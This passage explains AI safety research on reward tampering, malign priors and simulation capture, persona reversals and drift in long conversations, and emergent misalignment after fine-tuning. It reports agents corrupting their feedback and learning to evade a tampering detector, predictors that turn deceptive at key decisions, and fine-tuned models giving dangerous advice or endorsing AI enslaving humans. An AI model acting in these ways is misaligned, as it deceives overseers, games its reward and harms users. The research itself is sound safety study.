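The manipulator can also be the agent whose actions Hugh rates. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is and learns to maximize the satisfaction he reports. It could learn to make the user easier to satisfy, perhaps by making him more inclined to give high ratings. Today's assistants may be too limited to do this, but the same training could lead a more capable one to do it. In 2020 the researchers therefore looked for a way to remove this incentive.

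In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action and then learns from that action's score, which is given after the action has changed the world. If the action raises its own score by interfering with the ratings, the agent learns to interfere. In "decoupled approval", a method from Uesato and colleagues, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, the set of probabilities it gives to its possible actions. It carries out one, asks the human to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The effect is similar to describing each action to a supervisor before taking it, except that the supervisor doesn't have to keep up with the agent.

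The earlier corrupted database example, in which carrying out the overnight copy raises every score by 0.5, shows why this works. Suppose the agent currently chooses each plan half the time.

| Plan | Hugh's rating | Average score, ordinary training | Average score, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Overnight copy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Under decoupled approval, the plan the agent asks about is independent of the plan it carries out, so the corruption affects half of each plan's ratings. Both averages rise by 0.25, and parallel running still leads by 0.4.

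The general proof uses the same idea. Let *k* be the action the agent asks about in situation *s*, and π(k | s) the policy's probability of choosing it. The expression ∇ log π(k | s) is the change to the network that would most quickly make *k* more likely, and training multiplies this change by the observed score. As before, δ is the human's approval and c(s′) is the amount that the corruption adds. The average update is then

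E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

Because the corruption is independent, we can average it separately. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update, even if the human never notices it.

This result assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. If the overnight copy raised only the scores of overnight copies, its average would be 0.3 plus 0.5 times the chance that the agent carries it out. If the agent already chose the overnight copy more than 80% of the time, that average would exceed 0.7 and the agent would learn to choose it even more often. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that no method can learn from feedback that an attacker can corrupt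 arbitrarily. They also assume that the human rates actions accurately. Decoupling would not help against the contractor, who corrupts only the rating of the plan he wants, whatever the agent does.

### Agents that move the blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent's feedback depends on a score stored as the distance between two blocks. The agent can push or throw these blocks. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that opened a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. A network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval in place of a human.

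| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

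Policy gradients, the technique in the proof above, adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while Q-learning estimates a score for each action. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks but still crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes. The agent trained using decoupled approval with policy gradients crossed it at the same rate.

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. The plain approval agents judged each action separately instead of planning for later rewards, which alone cut tampering from 78% to 26% or 18%. They collected apples as intended and threw a block only when their route took them past one. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, although the Q-learning version tampered in 19% of episodes unless it was corrected for asking about some actions more often than others.

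The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Each method's results are averaged over only two training runs, though the researchers report little variation except among the ordinary agents. The approval was always accurate, and no agent could persuade or threaten whoever supplied it. The experiment therefore shows that trained agents will corrupt a record when they benefit from doing so, but not that they will deceive the person behind the record. For an approval predictor, the equivalent precaution would be to make the choice of plans Hugh rates independent of which plans the hospital carries out, which random human checks could do.

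### A camera inside a simulation

A predictor could learn to predict what comes through Hugh's camera, meaning the hospital's own rating form and database. Or it could learn to predict any process, anywhere, that would produce the data it has seen. Predictors of either kind would make the same predictions during training, because the hospital's database is one such process.

They could differ if the predictor gives weight to simulations. Suppose a future AI runs 99 software copies of the hospital, all with the same ratings up to today. A predictor of what gets written to the physical database can accept that the copies exist and ignore them, because none of them writes to that database. A predictor that considers any process matching the ratings so far has to count them. If it treats all 100 hospitals equally, 99% of the weight goes to simulations, and whoever runs them can decide the next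 rating in them.

Hubinger and colleagues call this problem "anthropic capture". A captured model might predict that events will continue normally until the simulators suddenly change them. If the model starts with a high prior that its data are simulated, no prompt would prevent the problem. A strange prompt could also lead the model to assign a higher probability to simulation. For example, if a prompt describes a lucky result from a truly random number generator, the model might infer that somebody arranged it.

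A model could misunderstand its camera in a less exotic way, by recognizing the hospital's prompt as a prompt and predicting what its writer would type next instead of Hugh's rating. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this fault because a model that has it is of little use. A vulnerability to simulations, however, would not necessarily show up in an ordinary product. The researchers want a safe predictor to have a "fixed, physical conceptualization" of its cameras, but they say nobody yet understands how models generalize from the details of how their training data is collected.

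### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

Christiano developed the idea of steering through simulations in a 2016 blog post about an idealized predictor that considers every computable process. It uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of a string of data is the total weight of all the programs that print it:

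P(x) ∝ Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program *p* that prints *x*

To predict the next digit after 0101, the predictor compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no real system can compute the prior exactly, although computable approximations exist, and that the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program.

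Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign". Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument by asking how a program could predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person and the room, or simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then find the person. The second program would take far longer to run, but the prior ignores running time, and the program might be shorter because the universe's starting conditions may be simpler to describe than the room's. A program could even simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and output what the person types in their simulation.

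Simple rules can produce complicated worlds, as in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Based on this example, Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe in which intelligent life evolves, along with a rule for reading data out of it. If the inhabitants discovered that their physics was simple, they would realize that their behaviour contributes to the universal prior. They could then look for civilizations that use this prior to make important decisions and work out what data those civilizations have seen.

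To influence a decision, the inhabitants would arrange for the part of their world that the program outputs to match those data. Each accurate prediction would keep their program in contention while others dropped out. When the important decision arrived, they would make a false prediction that served their own aims. Xu argues that a program that turns deceptive in this way need not be longer than one that is always honest, because it specifies only the physics and the inhabitants themselves decide to deceive.

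The ordinary explanation of the data is also at a disadvantage because it needs many bits to specify one particular camera in a whole universe, whereas the inhabitants can concentrate on data that somebody is using for an important decision. Xu suggests that they might care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes that could use such a prior, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these rough figures would save them 30 to 40 bits, multiplying their program's relative weight by a billion to a trillion.

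Christiano's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* retells the argument as a story about humanity's distant descendants. The descendants find that a Turing machine with only 22 states could produce their physics, and they devote a tiny fraction of their resources to influencing whoever might be running it. Even if there were just a 1% chance of them doing this, their program would lose only about 7 bits of relative weight.

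### Could the simulated agents steer the prediction?

In the same exchange, a critic objects that the inhabitants could not tell which events in their world the program outputs, because writing a digit to the output changes nothing inside the simulation. The critic imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. This gives 3⁸⁰ equally likely rules, and intelligence would not help the inhabitants guess the right one. Christiano replies that they could ignore the many rules they can't control and influence several others at once, for example by creating the most energetic events in their universe or arranging matter into star-sized patterns. A rule that reads something so conspicuous might be much shorter than one that reads the magnetization of a particular hard drive on Earth.

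*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another objection, about computation. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program could not simulate anyone using it or reason about it well enough to steer it, even though they could influence it. They could simulate people using a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour programs that give answers quickly. It would therefore give little weight to a program that has to simulate an entire universe first, so the beings inside could not influence it.

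A commenter replies that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can work out how to gain its trust without simulating all of it. The commenter adds that people believe theories of physics that would be extremely slow to simulate, so a useful prediction method need not favour fast programs. The essay's author answers that small departures from an ideal sometimes change the outcome completely. For instance, an idealized description of air flow that leaves out the thin layer next to an aircraft's wing gives the wrong answer about the wing.

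*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, finds a weakness in the universal prior, which doesn't assume that the predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts. Before any evidence comes in, the prior doesn't favour data from a robot's sensor over data from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants seek out decision makers would make the robot's data less surprising. A predictor that started by assuming its data came from a particular physical database would have less need for this explanation.

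The former sceptic still doubts the conclusion. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants would also have to care about influencing universes they can never visit. Each important moment that passed without interference would count against them too. The essay quotes a reply from Wei Dai, who argues that the simulators could avoid this loss by abandoning any simulation they had altered and starting a new one from the current state of the real world. The essay concludes that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

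### Whether trained networks consider such hypotheses

A trained network has a fixed number of parameters, which training adjusts gradually, and it does a limited amount of computation for each word. It does not search every program, and it could not run a universe in which civilizations evolve. One commenter on the former sceptic's essay notes that a limit on running time would usually rule out even our own universe as a hypothesis.

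The same discussion suggests that, even without a simulated universe, a search for good predictors might find a program that has its own aims and predicts accurately until an error would serve them. Mathematical limits on prediction error cap the total error a predictor can make, and another commenter thinks this offers protection. But the limits don't determine when the errors occur, and a single false rating of the overnight copy could be enough to let the contractor into the records.

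In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues more generally that fitting a neural network "implicitly uses a 'wrong' prior", which makes networks generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse. This could be a safety problem even if no network ever models a simulated civilization.

A language model can also represent the idea of a simulation without running one, because its training text discusses simulations. Considering the hypothesis that a simulator produced Hugh's ratings might take little more computation than considering that a contractor did. These arguments don't settle how much weight a trained model gives to the simulator hypothesis, but changing the clues on otherwise identical review forms could test this too. Suppose some forms pointed to a simulation run by a company with an interest in the overnight copy, but the instructions always asked for the rating in the hospital's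 database. The predictions of a predictor tied to that database should not shift towards the company's preferred rating.

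## Reversals of character within a conversation

A predictor might switch from modeling the right judge to modeling a different one partway through a conversation. Suppose a language model writes Hugh's comments on a long series of plans. In the first fifty comments, it raises concerns about allergy lists and downtime, as Hugh would. In the fifty-first, it praises a plan because the plan destroys records. In the 2023 LessWrong post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo argued that language models are prone to reversals of this kind. Nardo calls the character a developer wants a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after the good-natured Nintendo character Luigi and his nasty counterpart Waluigi. For an approval predictor, the waluigi would be an inverted persona.

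### Why a good character might bring in its opposite

Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite property. One reason is that rules mostly appear where people break them. Someone who sees a forum rule against discussing pink elephants will expect to find users discussing them. In Nardo's main example, a chatbot called Bob agrees that croissants are terrible and that he would never eat one. A reader who met this dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob loves croissants and is hiding it from the authorities. A model trained on novels should give that possibility some weight too.

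A description of a character also contains most of the information needed to describe its opposite. Picking out honesty, caution and concern for patients from all the traits a person might have takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes little more. If reversing Hugh took four extra bits, and each bit halved the weight as it does in the universal prior, the reversed Hugh would have a sixteenth of Hugh's weight. Stories also often pair opposites. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and live simply, while the villain, Cruella de Vil, is cruel to dogs and wants money and fur.

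A critic in the comments replies that how much description a reversal needs depends on how one measures it. In a short prompt for an evil version of Captain Picard from *Star Trek*, the evil part takes up between a fifth and a third of the text. The critic also finds the basic claim bizarre, arguing that training a chatbot to be nice makes mean behaviour harder to get, and that people notice the exceptions more because they are rare.

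These explanations suggest only that the opposite character is more likely than a random one. Nardo argues that it eventually takes over, because a single bad line rules out a sincerely good character, while good lines never rule out a bad character who is pretending to be good. Nardo concludes that waluigis are "attractor states", meaning that conversations drift towards them and stay there, so a long enough conversation will end with one.

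### Testing the argument with numbers

Suppose 5% of the characters a model might be playing are pretenders, who behave well on 98% of turns, and the other 95% are sincere and always behave well (all these numbers are invented). The chance that a pretender gets through 50 turns without a slip is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.364. After 50 good turns, the chance that the character is a pretender is

0.05 × 0.364 / (0.05 × 0.364 + 0.95) ≈ 1.9%

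The share of all conversations that have shown a reversal by then is 0.05 × (1 − 0.364), or about 3.2%.

| Turns | Chance of a pretender if all turns were good | Conversations that have shown a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The last column can never exceed 5%, because only pretenders reverse. Each good turn makes a pretender a little less likely, and these reductions accumulate over a long conversation, though they never rule a pretender out.

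The asymmetry doesn't change the pretender's average weight. On the first turn, there is a 0.1% chance of bad behaviour, which would raise the pretender's weight from 5% to 100%. Otherwise the weight falls to about 4.905%. The average of the two outcomes is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.04905, or 5%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Several commenters made this objection. One, on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, imagined a predictor that is unsure whether its data come from a program that always prints 0 or one that prints 0s and 1s at random. If the predictor generates digits one at a time and updates after each, it produces an endless string of 0s half the time, just as it would if it picked one program at the start and kept to it. By the same reasoning, a perfect predictor that writes a conversation turn by turn reverses character no more often than if it had picked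 one character before the first word.

Nardo agreed, called the original argument "sloppy", and accepted that the weights of a perfect Bayesian predictor must form a martingale.

The 5% limit depends on the other 95% of characters never turning bad, and another commenter doubted that a model would represent anyone who is certain to behave well forever. If every sincere character had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning bad at each turn of the conversation, about 63% of them would have done so after 1,000 turns. Long conversations would then usually go wrong because sincere characters had changed, not because pretenders had been there from the start.

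### What forgetting adds

A commenter tried to rescue the argument by pointing to the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. In a long conversation, the model loses the earliest evidence. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo's follow-up, treats a language model as a Markov chain, a system whose next step depends only on its present state. Here, that state is the text in the window.

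Suppose the context of the model in the example holds only the last ten turns. However long the good behavior lasts, the weight the model gives to the pretender never falls below 4.1%. Each new turn then has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of showing a reversal, so about 56% of conversations would show one within 1,000 turns, even though only 5% of the characters are pretenders.

This explains why a reversal would eventually come, but not why it would last, because the bad turn also drops out of the window. If the exposed pretender goes back to behaving well on 98% of turns, there is an 82% chance that the next ten turns are all good, leaving no trace of the reversal in the window. The commenter therefore assumed that a pretender, once exposed, has no reason to keep pretending and behaves badly from then on, so every later window contains bad behaviour. Even then the reversal isn't strictly permanent,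 because a language model gives every possible next word at least a small probability.

Nardo accepted that forgetting favours characters whom a short stretch of text can reveal, but conceded that reversals "aren't inevitable". A conversation can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly. Forgetting also can't explain a reversal in the first few exchanges, when the whole conversation is still in the context window. Nardo answered that a character who is pretending can reveal itself at any time, and that forgetting matters only to the claim that conversations change in only one direction.

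Reversals might also last because of patterns in fiction. One commenter pointed out that good characters in fiction turn out to be villains more often than they go from good to bad and back again. Another expected most of the effect to disappear if developers trained models on enough conversations in which an AI assistant stays helpful and recovers from small lapses. The model could then learn that assistants don't follow the conventions of fiction.

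### Sydney

Nardo's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, often called Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for turning rude and rebellious with its users. In one well-known case, the user had only asked when a film was showing. In a list of such conversations, Nardo saw Sydney switch from polite to rude but never back, as one would expect if rude behaviour ruled out the polite character but polite behaviour was consistent with both.

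But a list of a chatbot's worst conversations is a poor place to look for recoveries. People had reason to publish the conversations that ended badly, and the list doesn't show how many others stayed polite or returned to normal. Collecting only the 3.2% of conversations that went wrong in the invented example would also produce a list of striking reversals. A model can also continue a quarrel because the quarrel is already in the text, even if there was no pretender at the start.

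Commenters reported different behaviour in other models. One found that ChatGPT usually went back to its normal manner unless the user kept trying to prevent this. The same commenter found that in about half of the stories a model wrote about an AI taking over the world, the AI later turned benevolent.

Nardo also used Sydney to argue that RLHF can't remove pretenders and may make reversals worse, since a pretender behaves well while the raters are watching, just as the raters couldn't tell the flatterer's reviews from the conscientious reviewer's. But a critic pointed out that RLHF penalizes any character that misbehaves during training, roughly in proportion to how often it does so, and only pretenders that never misbehave in training avoid the penalty entirely. Others noted a rumour that Sydney had received less RLHF than ChatGPT, or none. If so, its behaviour couldn't show that RLHF makes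 reversals worse.

### Drift away from the Assistant

Later researchers could look for a change of character in a model's internal states. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same set of questions while playing each of 275 characters and as their usual self, the Assistant. They recorded each model's average internal state for each character. In all three models, these averages varied most along a direction running from fantastical figures, such as ghosts and bards, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The Assistant was close to the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average of the other characters to the Assistant.

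They then measured where each reply fell on this axis in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing, but drifted away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. All three models drifted this way, whichever of three models played the user.

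The results for individual messages are harder to reconcile with Nardo's one-way claim. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Earlier turns can still matter indirectly, because they influence what the user writes next.

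Models also returned to the Assistant character. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a criminal, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had complied with earlier ones every time. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor", the opposite of the attractor that Nardo proposed.

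A model can move far from the Assistant without reversing its values. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Across the characters, distance in one reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model gave harmful answers in the next. Lu and colleagues infer that leaving the Assistant makes harmful characters possible but doesn't determine whether the model adopts one. When they pushed the models far in that direction, the models usually took on a mystical or theatrical style rather than becoming the Assistant's exact opposite.

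The drifting conversations could still end badly. Qwen told one simulated user that the beliefs worrying the user's family were touching on something real. Llama encouraged a user in distress to withdraw from the world and didn't recognize the danger of suicide.

### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this with "activation capping", which stops the internal state from moving too far from the Assistant. Let *h* be the state at one layer of the network, *v* the direction of the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed. The state becomes

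h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position on the axis. If τ is 2 and the position is 5, nothing changes. If the position is −1, the formula adds 3 and brings it back to 2. The researchers set the limit close to the Assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts written to make the models adopt harmful characters, without lowering the overall score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The evidence for conversations that drifted without such a prompt is a handful of case studies, in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap in place. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's beliefs, and Llama recognized the other user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

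Capping keeps a model near the Assistant, but an approval predictor has to stay near Hugh to predict his ratings. A cap on this axis might instead pull it towards the opinions of an AI.

The three models were already well behind the leading ones when the study appeared, and Lu and colleagues tested them without the step-by-step reasoning that leading models now use. The users were simulated, and a single direction probably doesn't capture everything that makes up the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds a small follow-up on one of the study's conversations, in which Qwen had come to speak as a character called Aura. The experimenters applied the cap only while the model was writing. While the model was reading the user's messages, its position on the axis was largely the same whether it had been answering as Aura or as the Assistant. The experimenters suggest that the axis represents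 the user during these messages, and that the model's own character is active only while it writes. Aura might have persisted because the model could access the internal states from its earlier replies.

### Where long conversations settle

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors directly by having language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes with a copy of the same model and sometimes with a different one. They turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out alike but moved towards an end region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The squared distance from a model's average endpoint was 1.5 to 4.1 times as large for the nearest other model's endpoints as for its own. The same pattern appeared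 when the models had no side to defend.

When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's end region, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily. Long conversations can therefore have attractors, but in these debates the attractors were habits of a particular model, not the reverse of its character. In the best-known case, which Ko and Geiping recount, Anthropic reported in 2025 that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made largely of symbols. This was not a reversal either, because the friendliness became more extreme instead of giving way to hostility.

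### A long record of Hugh's verdicts

The predictor doesn't write any of the record of Hugh's verdicts, so it can't reveal a pretender there by happening to write a bad line, as it can in a conversation. A longer genuine record should make the predictor more confident that the verdicts are Hugh's. With the same invented numbers, 500 good verdicts in a row would reduce the pretender's weight from 5% to about 2 in a million.

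That confidence depends on the assumption that pretenders make mistakes on ordinary plans. A judge who rates every routine plan as Hugh would, and waits to deviate until the one plan that matters to him, would still have his 5% weight after 500 verdicts, just as more ratings of the same kind could not expose the flatterer. Language models also discount repeated evidence, which would slow the fall in a pretender's weight. Verdicts that no longer fit in the context window would have no effect unless the model had also trained on them.

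A single bad verdict should not make the predictor abandon Hugh either. In the example, one was enough to rule him out only because sincere characters never made mistakes, but the real Hugh skims summaries when he is tired. If he gives a bad verdict once in 200 times, then after 50 good verdicts and one bad one, the chance that the character is a pretender is about 9%, not 100%.

The conversational problem returns if the predictor writes many ratings in one session with its earlier ratings still in context. Suppose Arthur needs 1,000 ratings. If the predictor draws a new character for each rating, it will produce about one bad rating (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02). If it writes them all in one session, and a pretender who gives one bad rating keeps giving them, it will produce about 48 on average, all in the 5% of sessions that have a pretender. The hospital would usually see no problem, but occasionally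 most of a session's ratings would be reversed.

Experiments give more reason to expect a model to stop predicting Hugh gradually than to reverse suddenly. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies in which models followed their opening instructions less closely as a conversation went on. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested that the model pays less attention to the instructions as other text accumulates. Another study in the review found that models gradually stopped following the limits a user had set and went back to their default way of answering. None of these studies measured predicted verdicts, but if a hospital told a chat model at the start of a long session to rate every plan as Hugh would, the ratings might be close to Hugh's in the morning and closer to the Assistant's own by the afternoon.

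## Changes of character caused by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It alters the network itself, so a change of character it causes carries over into every later use, whereas a change within a conversation ends with that conversation. A hospital might build an approval predictor by fine-tuning a language model on Hugh's past verdicts. If some of those verdicts are bad, the model could learn a few wrong scores or learn to predict a different kind of reviewer.

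### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, on 6,000 coding examples. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, all the code had security vulnerabilities that the assistant never warned the user about. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the models gave dangerous advice, behaved deceptively and wrote that AI should enslave humans. This was the first example of emergent misalignment.

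Later studies show how large the effect can be. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the training on insecure code and had a language model score the answers to eight open-ended questions for alignment, from 0 to 100. The training lowered GPT-4o's average score from 93 to 68 and GPT-4.1's from 93 to 42. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of their answers to similar questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields.

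Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). In one, the assistant answers the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant's code is as insecure as before, but the user has asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. The model trained on the second dataset learned to write the same insecure code, so the broad effect came from the code being insecure when the user hadn't asked for that, not from the code alone.

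Dubiński and colleagues later found a limit to this result. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a question was framed as class material, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One such answer, to a question about gender roles, was that women belong in the kitchen. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, and models trained on secure code didn't show the effect at all.

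### What sort of author would write this

Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational examples do no broad harm because one can explain the assistant's behaviour without assuming malicious intentions. The persona selection model is a similar claim about training in general. Bayes' rule shows why a request could matter so much. Suppose the assistant might be a competent helper, a careless programmer or a saboteur, who would answer an ordinary request with insecure code and no warning 1%, 30% and 90% of the time respectively (these numbers are invented).

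| Insecure examples seen | Competent helper | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | about 0% | 0.03% | 99.97% |

One bad example mainly raises the weight of the careless programmer. After ten bad examples in a row, the saboteur has nearly all the weight, because a careless programmer would have got some of them right. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters supply it about equally often, so the weights stay about the same.

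The table leaves out a fourth candidate, an assistant who sabotages code but is decent about everything else. This character fits the training examples as well as the saboteur does, so only the prior can separate them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) cites a study in which Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. That would make sense if the model's pretraining text contained many generally malicious people and few who were malicious only about code.

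### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the new character inside the company's model GPT-4o. They first generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, it told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

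The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal state before and after training. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most on the test questions. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent.

The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active when a user tries to get round a chatbot's rules by having it play an unrestricted character. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them less misaligned. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

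Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as bad advice meant as satire. Training on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice activated a different feature, for understatement. If these features represent authors, the model sometimes inferred that the author was a satirist rather than a villain.

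Wang and colleagues found the same broad effect with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, with an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is one number and carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that the training drew on something the model could already represent. Some of the trained models referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

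Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature analysis on their four open models. Strengthening a single feature in one of Google's Gemma models made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Changing a single feature in the misaligned models could lower the rate to about 1%. Random features had almost no effect, but most of the features the researchers had picked for their meaning didn't induce misalignment either.

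Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. They suggest that the question-and-answer structure or the model-generated phrasing is important. The structure would matter if training text is evidence about its author, because a villainous answer to a user's question is much stronger evidence about the assistant than a villain's speech in a novel.

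### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for character traits without a sparse autoencoder. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method, which starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. For the trait "evil", as Li and colleagues summarise it, the model answers under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be kind. If *h* is the model's internal state, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

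v = average h when evil − average h when kind

Steering the model with a negative multiple of *v* suppresses the trait, which could undo an unwanted shift after fine-tuning. Researchers can also monitor the trait without retraining the model by measuring its position along *v*. Chen and colleagues reported that training on narrow data shifts a model's persona broadly, and that these shifts can account for emergent misalignment.

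Both methods show that a simple intervention can increase or reduce the harmful behaviour. But a direction that has this effect might represent a tone of voice, a set of opinions or a willingness to break rules, and the model could learn any of these without inferring a person who has them.

### Inoculation prompting

A user's request for bad behaviour can stop bad examples from changing the assistant's character. In inoculation prompting, developers therefore add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each training example, and remove the instruction after training. The instruction explains the insecure code, so the code is no longer evidence that the assistant is a saboteur.

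Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without the instruction, the models did not show emergent misalignment, but they had still learned the behaviour. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought it out, and instructions that mentioned writing code, even secure code, did so to some extent.

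Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) tested the method with flawed oversight. In a toy experiment, the overseer's influence made a model both playful and brief, but the researchers wanted only the playfulness. When the researchers asked for brevity in the training prompts, the trained model was nearly as playful as after ordinary training but had gained almost no brevity. If the prompt made the model briefer than the overseer favoured, training was predicted to make the model less brief than before.

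Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions could also bring back what inoculation had suppressed. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his liking for Wagner. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format of those answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Nine of them rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that instruction but did so almost every time with it. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

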